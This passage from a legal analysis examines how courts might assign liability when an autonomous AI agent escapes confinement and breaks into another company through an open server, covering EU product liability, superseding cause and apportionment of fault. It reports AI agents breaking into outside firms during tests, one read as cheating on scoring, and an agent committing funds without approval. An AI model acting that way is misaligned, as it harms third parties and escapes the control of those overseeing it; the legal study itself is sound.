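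The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. The recitals' example is an exploding glass bottle. An AI office assistant that breaks into a stranger's computer seems about as obvious a malfunction, so European claimants may already have something close to the malfunction doctrine that Ramakrishnan wants American courts to create.

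Once the claimant proves a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is typical of that defect. In technically complex cases, a claimant who would find it excessively difficult to prove a defect or the causal link need only show that it is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI works. Defendants can rebut all these presumptions.

None of this helps a claimant identify whose agent did the damage. Hugging Face did not know this when it announced the break-in. The directive's disclosure rules apply to a defendant who is already in court, while national law governs access to evidence held by third parties. A claimant may therefore get the Developer's test results but not the Tenant's connection records.

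### When several firms contributed to the harm

If several firms are liable under the directive for the same damage, the claimant can collect the full amount from any of them. The firm that pays can then claim against the others under national law. A small software company can agree with the maker of the product containing its software that the maker will not bring such a claim against it, but no contract can reduce what either firm owes the injured person.

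The directive also prevents a manufacturer from paying less because a third party contributed to the damage. The recitals give the example of a hacker who exploits a security weakness in a defective product. The same rule would apply to a careless Tenant, so a Developer whose defective agent passed through an open server would still owe the claimant full compensation. A court can reduce the award only if the injured person, or someone for whom that person is responsible, was at fault, for instance by failing to install a security update that would have prevented the damage.

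### When the new rules begin

The directive covers products that enter the EU market or go into service there after 8 December 2026, so it does not apply to the July attack, which happened before that date. Older products stay under the 1985 directive that the new one replaces, although a substantial update can bring an older AI system under the new rules.

A directive takes effect through national laws, which member states had to pass by 9 December. Less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve more had drafts, seven were at an early stage and five had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*,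 2026). If a country is late, claimants generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company.

### A company's loss and a consumer's loss

Only natural persons (human beings) can claim under the directive. If the Victim in the invented case is a company, it can recover none of its $10 million under the directive, even if the agent was plainly defective. It would have to use national rules on fault or contract, which the directive leaves in place. The EU has withdrawn a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier, and *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers are split over reviving such rules.

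The same company would do better in an American court that accepted the agent as a product, provided a Developer had sold the agent to the Operator. The Victim could seek about the same $3 million as in negligence, because American product liability, like negligence, covers damage to a company's property but generally excludes purely financial losses. If the Operator had built the agent for its own use, the Victim would have no product liability claim over the agent.

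Suppose that in 2027 a Developer sells a new agent in an EU country that has passed its law. A customer gives the agent a harmless task. The agent goes through the Tenant's open server and wipes a storage drive in the home of a self-employed translator, who has never dealt with any of these firms. The drive no longer works, and the translator pays a specialist to restore the files.

| The translator's loss | Cost | Does the directive cover it? |
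|---|---|---|
| The drive, used for both family and work | €400 | Yes, because the exclusion applies only to property used exclusively for work |
| Restoring family photographs | €3,000 | Yes |
| Restoring client invoices | €1,000 | No, because any professional use excludes data |
| Private letters that the agent copied but did not damage | Hard to value | No, although data-protection law may give a separate claim |

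The translator can therefore claim €3,400 from the Developer, and the Tenant's carelessness does not reduce that amount. A free backup of the photographs would probably have removed the €3,000 claim, because the translator would have lost no money on them. Few people would go to court over €3,400, but the directive lets others sue on behalf of several injured people. If the agent had wiped a thousand similar drives, a consumer organisation with the right to sue under national law could bring claims worth €3.4 million.

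## Deciding whether a later act ends an earlier firm's liability

Even if the Victim shows that a firm owed it a duty and was careless, the firm can argue that a later act or event was the real cause of the harm. Lawyers call a later act or event that contributes to the harm an intervening cause. Most intervening causes leave the earlier firm liable. One that ends its liability is called a superseding cause, and a firm that establishes one owes nothing for the harm that followed, however careless it was.

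A firm making this argument can concede factual cause and dispute only the scope of liability. In the invented case, the Operator's poor confinement and the Tenant's missing login both pass the but-for test. In *Garcia v. Colorado Cab Company, LLC* (2023), the Colorado Supreme Court gave the example of a rescuer struck by lightning at a house fire. The rescuer would not have been there without the fire, but whoever carelessly started it is generally not liable for the lightning injury.

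### The older test and the newer one

The older test is whether the later act was foreseeable or extraordinary. California still uses it. Under the Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction, *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025), the defendant must prove all four of these points for the defense to succeed: the third party acted after the defendant did, a reasonable person would find the third party's conduct highly unusual or extraordinary, the defendant had no reason to expect that conduct, and it led to a different kind of harm than one could reasonably have expected from the defendant's own conduct.

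The word "extraordinary" has caused trouble because it can mean either that nobody could have predicted the act or that ordinary people do not behave that way. In *Campodonico v. State Auto Parks* (1970), a California appeals court held that only the first meaning is correct. Ordinary people do not commit serious crimes, so the second meaning would excuse almost anyone who failed to guard against crime. Jurors could easily apply the second meaning to an AI agent by mistake, because a break-in is bizarre behaviour for an office assistant even if its Operator could have predicted it.

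The newer test, in section 29 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, limits liability to the risks that made the conduct careless. Section 34 applies the same limit where an independent act or a force of nature also caused the harm (Goldberg and Zipursky 2009). A court therefore asks why the conduct was careless, and then whether the risk of the harm that occurred was one of the reasons. Section 34 covers only physical harm, so for the Victim it mainly concerns the roughly $3 million that follows from damage to its own servers.

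The two tests usually give the same answer. The Colorado judges called them congruent and saw no need to choose, and Open Casebook says their conclusions are much the same. But the burden of proof can differ. In California, the defendant must prove a superseding cause. In Iowa, which follows the newer Restatement, the claimant must show that the harm was within the scope of liability, according to the Iowa Court of Appeals' *Hill v. Damm* (2011). California's rule is therefore better for a Victim with little evidence about how the attack unfolded.

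### Why a thief did not excuse the owner of a truck

In the D.C. Circuit's *Ross v. Hartman* (1943), a driver broke a local traffic ordinance by leaving a truck unattended in a public alley with the key in the ignition. Someone drove it away and ran over the claimant. The court held that the owner's negligence had caused the injury as a matter of law, so there was nothing for a jury to decide. Leaving the key was careless because a stranger might take the truck and hurt someone. If the theft excused the owner, the owner would never have to pay for the harm that removing the key is meant to prevent.

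*The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* (Kowert, 2017) quotes Judge Richard Posner making the same point about hospitals. A hospital that carelessly fails to watch a suicidal patient cannot call the suicide a superseding cause, because preventing it was the hospital's job.

In the early twentieth-century case *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge*, a railway carelessly spilled gasoline into a street. The court held that the railway would be liable if a bystander had ignited the gasoline by accident, but not if the bystander had done it on purpose. Most courts now ask only whether the later act was foreseeable, whether or not it was a crime, although Kowert notes that some still give crimes extra weight in borderline cases.

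An owner is not always liable for harm done with a stolen truck. In *Casey v. Corson and Gruman Company* (1955), a thief took a truck from a parking lot in Washington and crashed it many hours later in southern Virginia. The same court held that the owner's carelessness was too remote from the crash in time, place and circumstances. In *Colonial Parking, Inc. v. Morley* (1968), the crash came 32 hours after the theft but only twelve blocks away. The court placed this case between the two earlier ones and left the decision to the jury.

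The ordinance also helped the claimant in *Ross*. In *Richards v. Stanley*, the California Supreme Court found no duty but accepted that a statute against leaving keys in cars might have created one. A Tenant that leaves a login exposed has usually broken no comparable statute, so a Victim can use the reasoning in *Ross* but cannot expect a judge to decide the point without a jury.

### The Operator blames its agent

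The Operator in the invented case can argue that it assigned a lawful task and that the agent chose to break in. Kowert quotes a suggestion that the conduct of systems that learn from experience may be unpredictable enough to count as a superseding cause.

One difficulty is that a superseding cause has to be independent. Colorado's courts require it to be "fully independent of" the original negligence, which must not have set it in motion. The Operator started this agent and gave it its goal and tools. The other difficulty is the reasoning in *Ross*. If the Operator was careless because it confined the agent badly, the danger was that the agent would get out and do damage, which is what happened. Posner's example of a zoo fits even better than the hospital. A zoo that lets a tiger escape is still liable when the tiger mauls someone.

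The Operator would have a better argument if it had been careless in a different way. Suppose it confined the agent well, but assigned it to sort medical records without checking that it would keep them private. While doing so, the agent finds an unknown flaw in its confinement and attacks the Victim. The agent would not have been running without that assignment, so the assignment passes the but-for test. But the assignment was careless because it put patients' privacy at risk. Section 30 of the newer Restatement rules out liability when the careless aspect of the conduct does not generally increase the risk of the harm that occurred. The Victim's lawyers therefore need to identify a precaution against break-ins that the Operator failed to take.

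### California's ban on the autonomy defence

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which began as Assembly Bill 316, bars the simplest version of the Operator's argument. A defendant who developed, modified or used the AI "may not assert" that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The nonprofit suing OpenAI relies on this ban. Subdivision (c) preserves every other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and lets defendants present evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

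The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no defendant who had won a case by arguing that an AI acted autonomously. It cited an attempt by Air Canada, which told a tribunal in British Columbia that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay the passenger about 812 Canadian dollars. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill because they feared that judges would exclude all evidence about an AI system, even if it was relevant to causation, foreseeability or other parties' fault. Subdivision (c) of the enacted law protects evidence on those three subjects.

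Under the ban, an Operator cannot defend itself merely by telling jurors that the agent acted on its own. It can still tell them that the agent used a flaw nobody knew about and that no reasonable firm would have expected this. The two arguments involve much of the same evidence, so the ban is narrower than it sounds. It probably stops an Operator from naming the agent as the third party in a superseding cause defence. Jurors probably cannot assign the agent a percentage of the fault either, because software is neither a person nor an entity. This protects the Victim, since nobody would pay any share assigned to the agent.

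The Tenant did not develop, modify or use the agent, so the ban does not apply to it. Even in California, it can argue that the agent's attack ended the Tenant's liability. But if the Tenant's own AI coding assistant had put the server online without a login, the ban would stop the Tenant from blaming the assistant.

### The Operator blames the Tenant

The Operator can also argue that the Tenant's open server was a superseding cause, since a login requirement would have kept the agent out. But a superseding cause has to come after the defendant's carelessness, and the server was already open when the Operator released its agent.

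Even if the Tenant had opened the server later, that act would probably not count as extraordinary, because ordinary carelessness by someone else rarely does. In *Derdiarian v. Felix*, a contractor had failed to secure a roadside construction site. A driver who had skipped his epilepsy medication had a seizure and crashed into the site, knocking a worker into a container of boiling liquid. New York's highest court let a jury decide whether the contractor was liable, because the contractor could be liable without having foreseen exactly how the accident would happen. An escaped agent finding an open server is much less surprising than that crash.

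A better precedent for the Operator is *Braun v. New Hope Township*, which Kowert also describes. A farmer's tractor broke a "road closed" sign. The township found out and put the sign back, but lower than before and at the side of the road instead of the middle. Someone had an accident there a month later, and the court held that the township's poor repair relieved the farmer of liability. The equivalent would be if the Operator warned the Host about its escaped agent, and the Host promised to remove the agent but did it badly. In the invented case, however, the Tenant never knew the agent existed.

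The Tenant's carelessness can still help the Operator by reducing its percentage share of the damages.

### The Tenant blames the agent

The attack did at least come after the Tenant's mistake, and the Tenant can add that the attack would have been a crime if a person had carried it out. Most courts would not need to decide whether an attack that no human intended is more like arson or a dropped match, but the parties would have to argue that question in a court that still followed *Watson*.

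The result depends on why leaving the server open was careless. This server ran strangers' code, so the Tenant is in a position like that of the truck's owner in *Ross*. If the only danger had been to the Tenant's own files, an attack on another company would fall outside the risk that made leaving the server open careless. The intruder being an AI agent makes little difference, because a login is meant to keep out both human and automated intruders.

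*Casey* gives the Tenant a fallback argument. Physical distance means little on the internet, but elapsed time and intermediate steps still matter. If the agent attacked the Victim directly from the open server within an hour, the case is close to *Ross*. If it found a password there, passed through three other firms and reached the Victim two weeks later, the Tenant could reasonably argue that its mistake was too remote.

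Judges can disagree about remoteness even when they apply the same test. In the Iowa Supreme Court's *Mitchell v. Cedar Rapids Community School District* (2013), a 14-year-old special education student left school early without permission, and another student raped her off campus that afternoon. The court upheld a jury's negligence verdict against the school. Justice Waterman dissented, arguing that the school's role was too attenuated for liability under either traditional law or the newer Restatement. The school was at least responsible for looking after the 14-year-old, whereas the Tenant had no connection with the Victim, so a judge who shares Waterman's view would probably find the Tenant not liable.

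### How broadly to describe the risk

The result of each argument can depend on how a lawyer describes the risk. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, expects claimants to describe it in general terms and defendants to focus on the particular chain of events. The table applies several descriptions to the invented case.

| Description of what happened | Could the Operator have foreseen it? | Could the Tenant have foreseen it? |
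|---|---|---|
| Somebody suffered a loss | Yes, but this would cover almost any accident | Yes, with the same problem |
| A break-in at another company | Yes, if the agent was badly confined and could reach the internet | Yes, because the server ran strangers' code |
| A break-in through an unprotected server | Probably, because such servers are common | Yes, because it left one open |
| A break-in by an AI agent with a lawful task | Arguable if nothing similar had happened before | Doubtful before July 2026, more likely since |
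| This agent's exact route to this Victim | No | No |

Courts generally reject the last description. The Judicial Council of California quotes a ruling that only the "general character" of the event or harm has to be foreseeable. That still leaves several levels of generality to choose from, and according to a comment to section 29 of the newer Restatement, no rule can identify the right one. Where plausible descriptions lead to different results, the comment leaves the choice to the jury's common sense.

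*Hill v. Damm* depended on how broadly to describe the risk. A school bus company let a 13-year-old girl off near the business of a man whom police were investigating for sexually abusing her, even though her mother had had her route changed. The man had arranged her murder. The trial judge ended the case against the company, reasoning that it only had to guard against further abuse. The Iowa Court of Appeals reversed because a jury could have described the risk as physical harm in general. The company knew the girl's situation was serious, and one of its drivers had predicted over the radio that the man would kill her.

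Defendants can also divide an event into steps until one step looks surprising. In the Colorado case, a taxi company had not fitted a partition between the front and back seats. A passenger attacked the driver, beat a man who came to help, then stole the taxi and ran the man over. An intermediate court split the seven-minute event into three crimes and held that the theft and the use of the taxi as a weapon were superseding causes. The Colorado Supreme Court restored the jury's verdict against the company, because judges should decide such questions themselves only in the clearest cases. The ruling is a good argument against an Operator's lawyers if they divide an agent's log in the same way, into an escape, a stolen password and an attack.

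Abungu argues that AI companies should not benefit from unpredictability they built into their products. Developers choose models for their better performance even though nobody can fully explain them, and let agents act without asking. Many states let judges consider foreseeability when deciding whether a duty exists, so a claim can fail before a jury hears it. Abungu wants judges in those states to treat any personal injury as foreseeable if it results from the misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended) of the defendant's autonomous agent. Jurors would still decide whether the particular harm was within the scope of liability.

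The law professors Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object to removing foreseeability from the question of duty, partly because people cannot take precautions against harms they cannot foresee. Abungu replies that companies might take general precautions, such as using more transparent models. This reply is not very convincing, since the simple decision trees Abungu offers as an alternative could not do an agent's work. The point about autonomy is stronger, because a company can decide which actions need a person's approval even though it cannot predict everything its agent will try. That applies to an Operator at least as much as to a Developer, although Abungu's proposal covers only Developers.

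The proposal would not help the Victim in any case, because it is limited to personal injury. Gabriel Weil's idea, which Abungu discusses, would be more useful. Courts would apply a broad view of foreseeability to the scope of liability itself, so that a Developer is liable if it could have anticipated the general risk. *Acting with AI* points out that general foreseeability helps establish a duty but does not settle how to divide fault among several parties. In the invented case, all four firms could have foreseen "a break-in", so that broad description would keep them all as possible defendants without showing which was most to blame.

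### What the incidents of 2026 do to a plea of surprise

Under another comment to section 29, earlier incidents can make a risk foreseeable when it would not otherwise have been. By the end of August 2026, anyone could read that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into outside companies during tests, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked partly from a server that required no login. In California, a laboratory that runs a similar test in 2027 would find it very hard to prove that it had no reason to expect a break-in. It would not help the laboratory much if the break-in used a new software flaw, because only the general character of the event has to be foreseeable. The Tenant's position is also weaker, because the July attack is a public example of what an agent can do with an open server.

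The incidents are less damaging to a firm whose agent does ordinary office work with its safeguards on. Such a firm can argue that its agent posed a different risk, because OpenAI's agents had instructions to hack and no filters to stop them. That argument will become less persuasive if office assistants also start to break into other companies.

Jurors also should not hold the incidents against a firm's earlier conduct, because they have to judge the firm by what it knew or should have known at the time. Anthropic's models broke into an outside organisation in April, but the public did not learn of it until 30 July, so a claimant could not use that break-in to show what another laboratory should have expected in June. A claimant could use OpenAI's internal warnings from May and June against OpenAI, but not against a competitor that had no way of hearing about them.

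### Whether comparative fault has replaced the doctrine

Kowert argues that superseding cause has lost most of its importance because juries can now divide fault by percentage. The doctrine developed when courts had to hold a defendant liable for all of the harm or none of it. Finding a superseding cause let a judge choose none when the defendant had been slightly careless and someone else had then done something much worse. The Colorado jury, for example, could instead put 45% of the fault on the taxi company and 55% on the attacker. Kowert therefore expects later acts to reduce an AI developer's share more often than they end its liability.

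The U.S. Supreme Court rejected a stronger version of this argument in *Exxon v. Sofec* (1996), a maritime case. An Exxon tanker broke away from its mooring and ran aground several hours later. Exxon sued the companies responsible for the mooring, but the lower courts blamed the captain's navigation after the breakaway and awarded Exxon nothing for the grounding. Exxon argued that comparative fault had made superseding cause obsolete. The Court found it consistent to divide damages only among parties whose conduct was a proximate cause of the harm. *Collision at sea* (Hooke, 1999) argues that comparative fault and superseding cause are irreconcilable in maritime law.

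The Court is right that the questions are separate. If lightning strikes a rescuer, a court must decide whether the person who started the fire should pay at all before it can decide what percentage of the injury to assign to that person. But Kowert's prediction fits the invented case well, because neither the open server nor the attack resembles lightning. The Operator would have a stronger argument on facts closer to Exxon's, where the later mistake was the claimant's own. If the Victim's security staff discovered the agent and left it running for two days to study it, when they could have disconnected it within minutes, the Operator could ask the court to exclude the damage from those two days altogether.

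## Dividing the damages among those at fault

Once a court has decided which firms are liable, the jury normally assigns a percentage of the fault to each party responsible, which can include the victim. State law then determines whether a firm pays only its own percentage, and who bears the loss if a firm cannot pay.

Suppose the Victim has proved its case against the Operator, the Tenant and the Host, and the court allows the full $10 million, although current law would probably cover only about $3 million of it. The Host is liable because it did nothing after someone reported the open server. The jury puts 60% of the fault on the Operator, 20% on the Tenant, 10% on the Host and 10% on the Victim, whose staff missed a serious alert over a weekend. The Tenant is a small company that can pay only $0.5 million.

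### How jurors choose the percentages

The American Law Institute wrote the apportionment volume of its *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* in response to the spread of comparative fault to nearly every state. Under section 8, jurors weigh how blameworthy each party's conduct was and how strongly it contributed to the harm. Bublick (2003), in *The End Game of Tort Reform*, explains that blameworthiness covers a party's intentions and abilities as well as how unreasonable its conduct was.

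In the invented case, it makes sense to give the Operator the largest share because it started the agent and could have stopped it at any point. Warnings like those OpenAI had in May and June would increase that share. The other percentages are easier to dispute. The Tenant created the opening, but only by forgetting to require a login, while the Host knew about the server and left it running, so another jury could easily swap their shares.

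Bublick complains that the test mixes two things with no common scale and gives jurors little guidance. The Restatement accepts that nobody can precisely compare different kinds of wrongdoing, but points out that juries routinely put numbers on things that are hard to compare.

### The Victim's own share

Until the twentieth century, a claimant who was even slightly careless usually recovered nothing. Most states now reduce the award by the claimant's percentage of fault, and many award nothing once that percentage is high enough. The table applies the main rules to the $10 million loss. Its state counts come from *Contributory Negligence/Comparative Fault Laws in All 50 States* (2018), a survey by the law firm Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer that was last updated in June 2026.

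| Rule | Where it applies | Award if the Victim is 10% at fault | 50% at fault | 51% at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative fault | Ten states, including California and Washington | $9 million | $5 million | $4.9 million |
| Modified, with a 51% bar | 25 states, including Texas and Illinois | $9 million | $5 million | Nothing |
| Modified, with a 50% bar | Ten states, including Colorado and Georgia | $9 million | Nothing | Nothing |
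| Contributory negligence | Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and Washington, D.C. | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The remaining state, South Dakota, lets a careless claimant recover only if its negligence was slight. Louisiana adopted the 51% bar for accidents from 1 January 2026, so the bar would apply to a claim there over an attack in July.

Stanford law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom described the weakness of these cut-offs in The Wall Street Journal's *Comparative-Negligence Laws & Car-Accident Claims* (2026). A claimant who is 50.1% at fault gets nothing, while one who is 49.9% at fault may recover a large sum. Hugging Face's share of fault would probably fall well below the cut-off, since responding slowly over a weekend is much less serious than continuing a hacking test after two warnings.

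The number of defendants can matter too. Some states compare the claimant's fault with the combined fault of all the defendants, but Minnesota compares it with each defendant's fault separately. Suppose a Minnesota jury put 45% of the fault on the Operator, 15% on the Tenant, 10% on the Host and 30% on the Victim. The Victim could recover from the Operator but not from the Tenant or the Host, because it was more at fault than either of them. A long chain of Intermediaries makes it more likely that the Victim can't recover from some defendants, since each additional firm tends to reduce the others' shares.

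### When the Tenant cannot pay

With the original percentages, the Tenant owes $2 million but can pay only $0.5 million. Either someone else pays the remaining $1.5 million or the Victim does not receive it.

Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. The Operator pays $6 million, the Host pays $1 million and the Tenant pays its $0.5 million, so the Victim collects $7.5 million. The Victim bears the other $2.5 million, of which $1 million reflects its own fault and $1.5 million is the unpaid part of the Tenant's share.

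Joint and several liability lets the Victim collect the whole $9 million award from any one defendant. The Victim would probably choose the Operator, which would then claim contribution from the others. The Host pays the Operator $1 million and the Tenant pays $0.5 million. The Operator bears the remaining $7.5 million, made up of its own $6 million share and the $1.5 million the Tenant could not pay.

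A third approach reallocates the unpaid amount among everyone else at fault, including the Victim. Their shares total 80%, so the Operator takes 60/80 of the $1.5 million, or $1.125 million, and the Host and the Victim each take 10/80, or $187,500 each. The Victim collects $7.125 million from the Operator, $1.1875 million from the Host and $0.5 million from the Tenant, for a total of $8.8125 million.

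| Who bears the $10 million | Several liability | Joint and several liability | Reallocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | $6 million | $7.5 million | $7.125 million |
| Tenant | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Host | $1 million | $1 million | $1.1875 million |
| Victim | $2.5 million | $1 million | $1.1875 million |

Reallocation seems the fairest of the three, because the Tenant's lack of money is no more the Operator's fault than the Victim's. It is also more work for the court, which has to establish that the Tenant cannot pay before changing anyone else's share.

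### Which states use which rule

Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018) lists 14 states with several liability, including Arizona, Florida and Georgia. Only seven keep joint and several liability in full: Alabama, Delaware, Maryland, Massachusetts, North Carolina, Rhode Island and Virginia. Four of those seven also follow the contributory negligence rule, under which a Victim that was 10% at fault would recover nothing for negligence.

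The other 29 states use a mixture, often with a threshold. South Carolina does not apply the joint rule to a defendant with less than half of the total fault, according to *Joint and Several Liability*, a list of reforms kept by ATRA, a group that campaigns to limit lawsuits. The Operator would owe the Victim the whole award there, but the Host would owe only its own $1 million.

California is in the mixed group, but it applies different rules to different types of loss. Defendants remain jointly and severally liable for economic losses such as repair bills, and owe only their own shares of non-economic losses such as pain and suffering. All of a company's losses in a case like this are economic, so in California the Victim could collect $9 million from the Operator or, if the Operator had disappeared, from a Host that was only 10% at fault. Justia's *Joint and Several Liability in Personal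 Injury Lawsuits* notes the criticism that such results punish minor participants too heavily.

States also differ in how they reallocate uncollectable shares. Connecticut starts from several liability but can divide an uncollectable share among the remaining defendants, as Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer note. If the Victim took no part of the shortfall, it would collect the full $9 million. Another reform on ATRA's list applies when a claimant is still unpaid six months after the judgment, and exempts any defendant whose fault is no greater than the claimant's. The Host would owe nothing extra under that rule, because its 10% share of the fault equals the Victim's.

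### Claiming contribution

The Operator bears $7.5 million if the state divides contribution by fault and leaves the shortfall with the firm that paid. California's courts instead make the solvent defendants share the shortfall in proportion to their fault, so there the Operator would bear about $7.29 million and the Host about $1.21 million.

The Uniform Contribution Among Tortfeasors Act of 1955, which many states have adopted at least in part, originally divided damages more crudely. Open Casebook's *Uniform Contribution Among Tortfeasors Act (1955)* points out that its "pro rata" shares are equal shares. Three liable defendants would each owe $3 million of the $9 million award. The Host's bill would triple, and the Operator would bear only $5.5 million after collecting $3 million from the Host and $0.5 million from the Tenant. Equal shares make little sense once a jury has set percentages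 of fault, though they suit a case in which nobody can tell who was more to blame.

The time limit for a contribution claim generally starts when the firm pays, not when the accident happens. An Intermediary that the Victim never sued may therefore face a claim from the Operator years later, after the Victim's own deadline has passed. Even after contribution, a contract between the Host and the Tenant can shift the Host's share again.

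### When one firm settles

Most lawsuits settle, and defendants often settle at different times. Suppose the Host settles with the Victim for $0.4 million before trial, and the jury later finds the Host 10% at fault. Its share of the loss would have been $1 million, so either the Victim or another defendant has to bear the remaining $0.6 million.

Some states subtract what the Host paid from the damages. In a state with joint and several liability, the Operator and the Tenant would still owe $8.6 million. The Victim would collect its full $9 million, but the Operator would bear $8.1 million, because the settlement usually protects the Host from contribution claims. Other states subtract the Host's share instead. The remaining defendants would owe $8 million, the Operator would bear $7.5 million as before, and the Victim would collect only $8.4 million.

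The positions reverse if the Host overpays. If it had settled for $2 million, a state that subtracts the payment would leave the Victim with $9 million and reduce the Operator's cost to $6.5 million. In a state that subtracts the share, the Victim would keep the excess and collect $10 million in total, despite its carelessness. Under several liability, the Operator owes $6 million regardless of the settlement.

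The wording of the release can determine which method applies. White and Williams' *Contribution and Implied Indemnity*, a chart of state rules, describes an Arkansas statute that protects a settling firm from contribution claims only if the release reduces the victim's claim against the others by that firm's share. California subtracts the payment from the victim's claim, but a judge can refuse to protect a settlement far below the firm's likely share. Without that check, the Victim could settle with the Host for almost nothing and collect the rest from the Operator.

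According to Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer, most states let an Operator that settles with the Victim claim contribution from the Host or the Tenant only if the settlement also ended that party's liability to the Victim.

### Absent and unidentified parties

If OpenAI had never come forward, Hugging Face could have sued only the firms along the route. Bloomberg Law's *Contributory Negligence and Apportionment of Fault* explains that some states let jurors assign fault to a third party and others forbid it.

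Suppose nobody can identify the Operator in the invented case. If a several-liability state still lets jurors assign it 60% of the fault, and they do, the Victim collects $1 million from the Host and $0.5 million from the Tenant, and bears the other $8.5 million. An Arizona court did something similar in a case Bublick cites, comparing a bar's carelessness in handling a fight with the fault of an unidentified attacker.

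If the state bars jurors from assigning fault to an absent party, they have to divide all of the fault among the three firms in court. If they keep the same proportions, the Tenant's share rises to 50%, and the Host's and the Victim's rise to 25% each. The Victim then collects $2.5 million from the Host and $0.5 million from the Tenant. The Host pays more than twice as much for the same mistake because the main wrongdoer, which is absent, is assigned no share.

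In *DaFonte v. Up-Right* (1992), California's supreme court held that jurors should compare the fault of everyone who contributed to an injury, including those who are not defendants. The ruling would not save the Host much in this case, because it would still be jointly liable for the Victim's economic losses. Although it bore 10% of the fault, the Host would pay $8.5 million after the Tenant's contribution.

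### When the agent's act would be an intentional wrong

The firms in the invented case were careless, but a person who did what the agent did would have committed an intentional wrong. States disagree about whether jurors can compare the fault of a careless defendant with that of a deliberate one. By 2003, according to Bublick, courts in 22 states had recently considered the question. Fourteen states, including California, allowed the comparison in at least some cases, and eight refused.

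In *Brandon v. County of Richardson*, a rape victim named Brandon reported the crime to a Nebraska sheriff, who did nothing to protect Brandon from the two attackers. They committed murder within the week. The trial judge found the county negligent but assigned 85% of the non-economic damages to the murderers, which left the county owing about $17,000. Nebraska's supreme court reversed that division because state law did not allow courts to compare the county's fault with the murderers'. Bublick argues that such comparisons can in effect cancel a duty to protect people from crime, since the criminal will nearly always seem far more at fault than the party that failed to stop the crime.

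An AI agent cannot be assigned a share of the fault, so jurors would divide the fault between the careless firms. The Victim is therefore better off than if a human had carried out the attack. If a hacker with no money had used the Tenant's server, jurors in some states could assign most of the fault to the hacker, and nobody would pay that share. When an agent carries out the attack, a large share falls on the Operator, which can probably pay.

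The Operator could owe the full $10 million if legislators treated the agent's intent as the Operator's own, as the LessWrong post on no-fault liability proposed. Most courts do not let an intentional wrongdoer reduce the damages by blaming a careless victim. A California appeals court refused to let a batterer do this in *Heiner v. Kmart* (2000).

The intermediaries could also owe more. Under Section 14 of the apportionment Restatement, a party that carelessly fails to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong is liable for the wrongdoer's share as well as its own. The Restatement contrasts this with a carmaker whose airbag fails when another driver deliberately rams the car. The carmaker isn't liable for the driver's share, because airbags protect people in crashes generally.

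A login is mainly meant to keep out deliberate intruders, so the Tenant looks more like someone who failed to guard against an attack than like the carmaker. It could reply that it never undertook to protect the Victim. The argument against the Tenant matters little because the Tenant has only $0.5 million, but the same reasoning could make a rich Host liable for the Operator's 60%.

### Classifying how the user and the agent worked together

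*Acting with AI*, by Yiheng Yao of Stanford, sorts interactions between people and AI systems into three types to help assign responsibility when an agent causes harm. In pure tool use, a person controls each step, and ordinary law on defective products and warnings applies. In collaborative planning, either the person or the system chooses the goal or plan, and the other carries it out. In autonomous drift, the system replaces the person's objective with one of its own.

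In Yao's example of collaborative planning, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He had chosen the goal but not the means, so Yao would place much of the responsibility on whichever firm let the agent make such a commitment without asking him. In a case of drift, Yao would end the user's liability and hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

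A court would use the agent's log to classify the specific step that caused the harm. It would ask whether a person had set an overall objective, whether a chain of subgoals connected that objective to the step, whether the step was within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent crossed a high-risk boundary without confirmation. An unauthorised step that still served the user's objective counts as collaborative planning. The July attack is therefore hard to classify, because a court could treat it as a forbidden means to the assigned goal of scoring well or decide that cheating on the scoring was a new goal.

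For that attack, the answer would not shift damages from one firm to another, because OpenAI was the user, the Operator and the Developer. It could matter a great deal when an Operator buys its agent from a separate Developer. But the classification does not produce percentages, and it leaves out the Tenant, which gave the agent no instructions, shared no plan with it and did not build it. The log might show that the agent found a server without a login, but not whether the Tenant had ignored a warning about it.

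### Drawing the chain as a graph

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a diagram with room for more parties. Its nodes are people, companies and AI agents, and its arrows show who influenced whom. Each arrow has a description, such as "control prompt", and a heavy, moderate or light weight. The diagram is meant to trace an agent's conduct back to the people and companies behind it.

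The weights depend on three features of the AI system that serve as evidence of fault. Its goals are evidence of intent, its ability to predict consequences is evidence of what its makers could foresee, and its safeguards are evidence of how much care they took. In one example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches other agents that copy protected material. If the developer rewarded fast data collection and ignored warnings in the system's logs, the developer's arrow gets a large weight and the innocent user's gets a small one. If the user told the agent to bypass access restrictions, both arrows get large weights.

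A lawyer could add the Tenant to this graph as a company, with an arrow labelled "left server open without a login", but weighing that arrow is harder. The Tenant did not choose the agent's goals and had no access to its predictions, so only the question about safeguards applies, and it would have to cover the Tenant's server instead of the agent's design. Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge that the graph will need new kinds of nodes and arrows when agents influence one another on shared platforms. They suggest adding the platform's operator, whose decision to allow unmoderated interaction would count as a choice about safety. This could also cover a Host that ignored a report.

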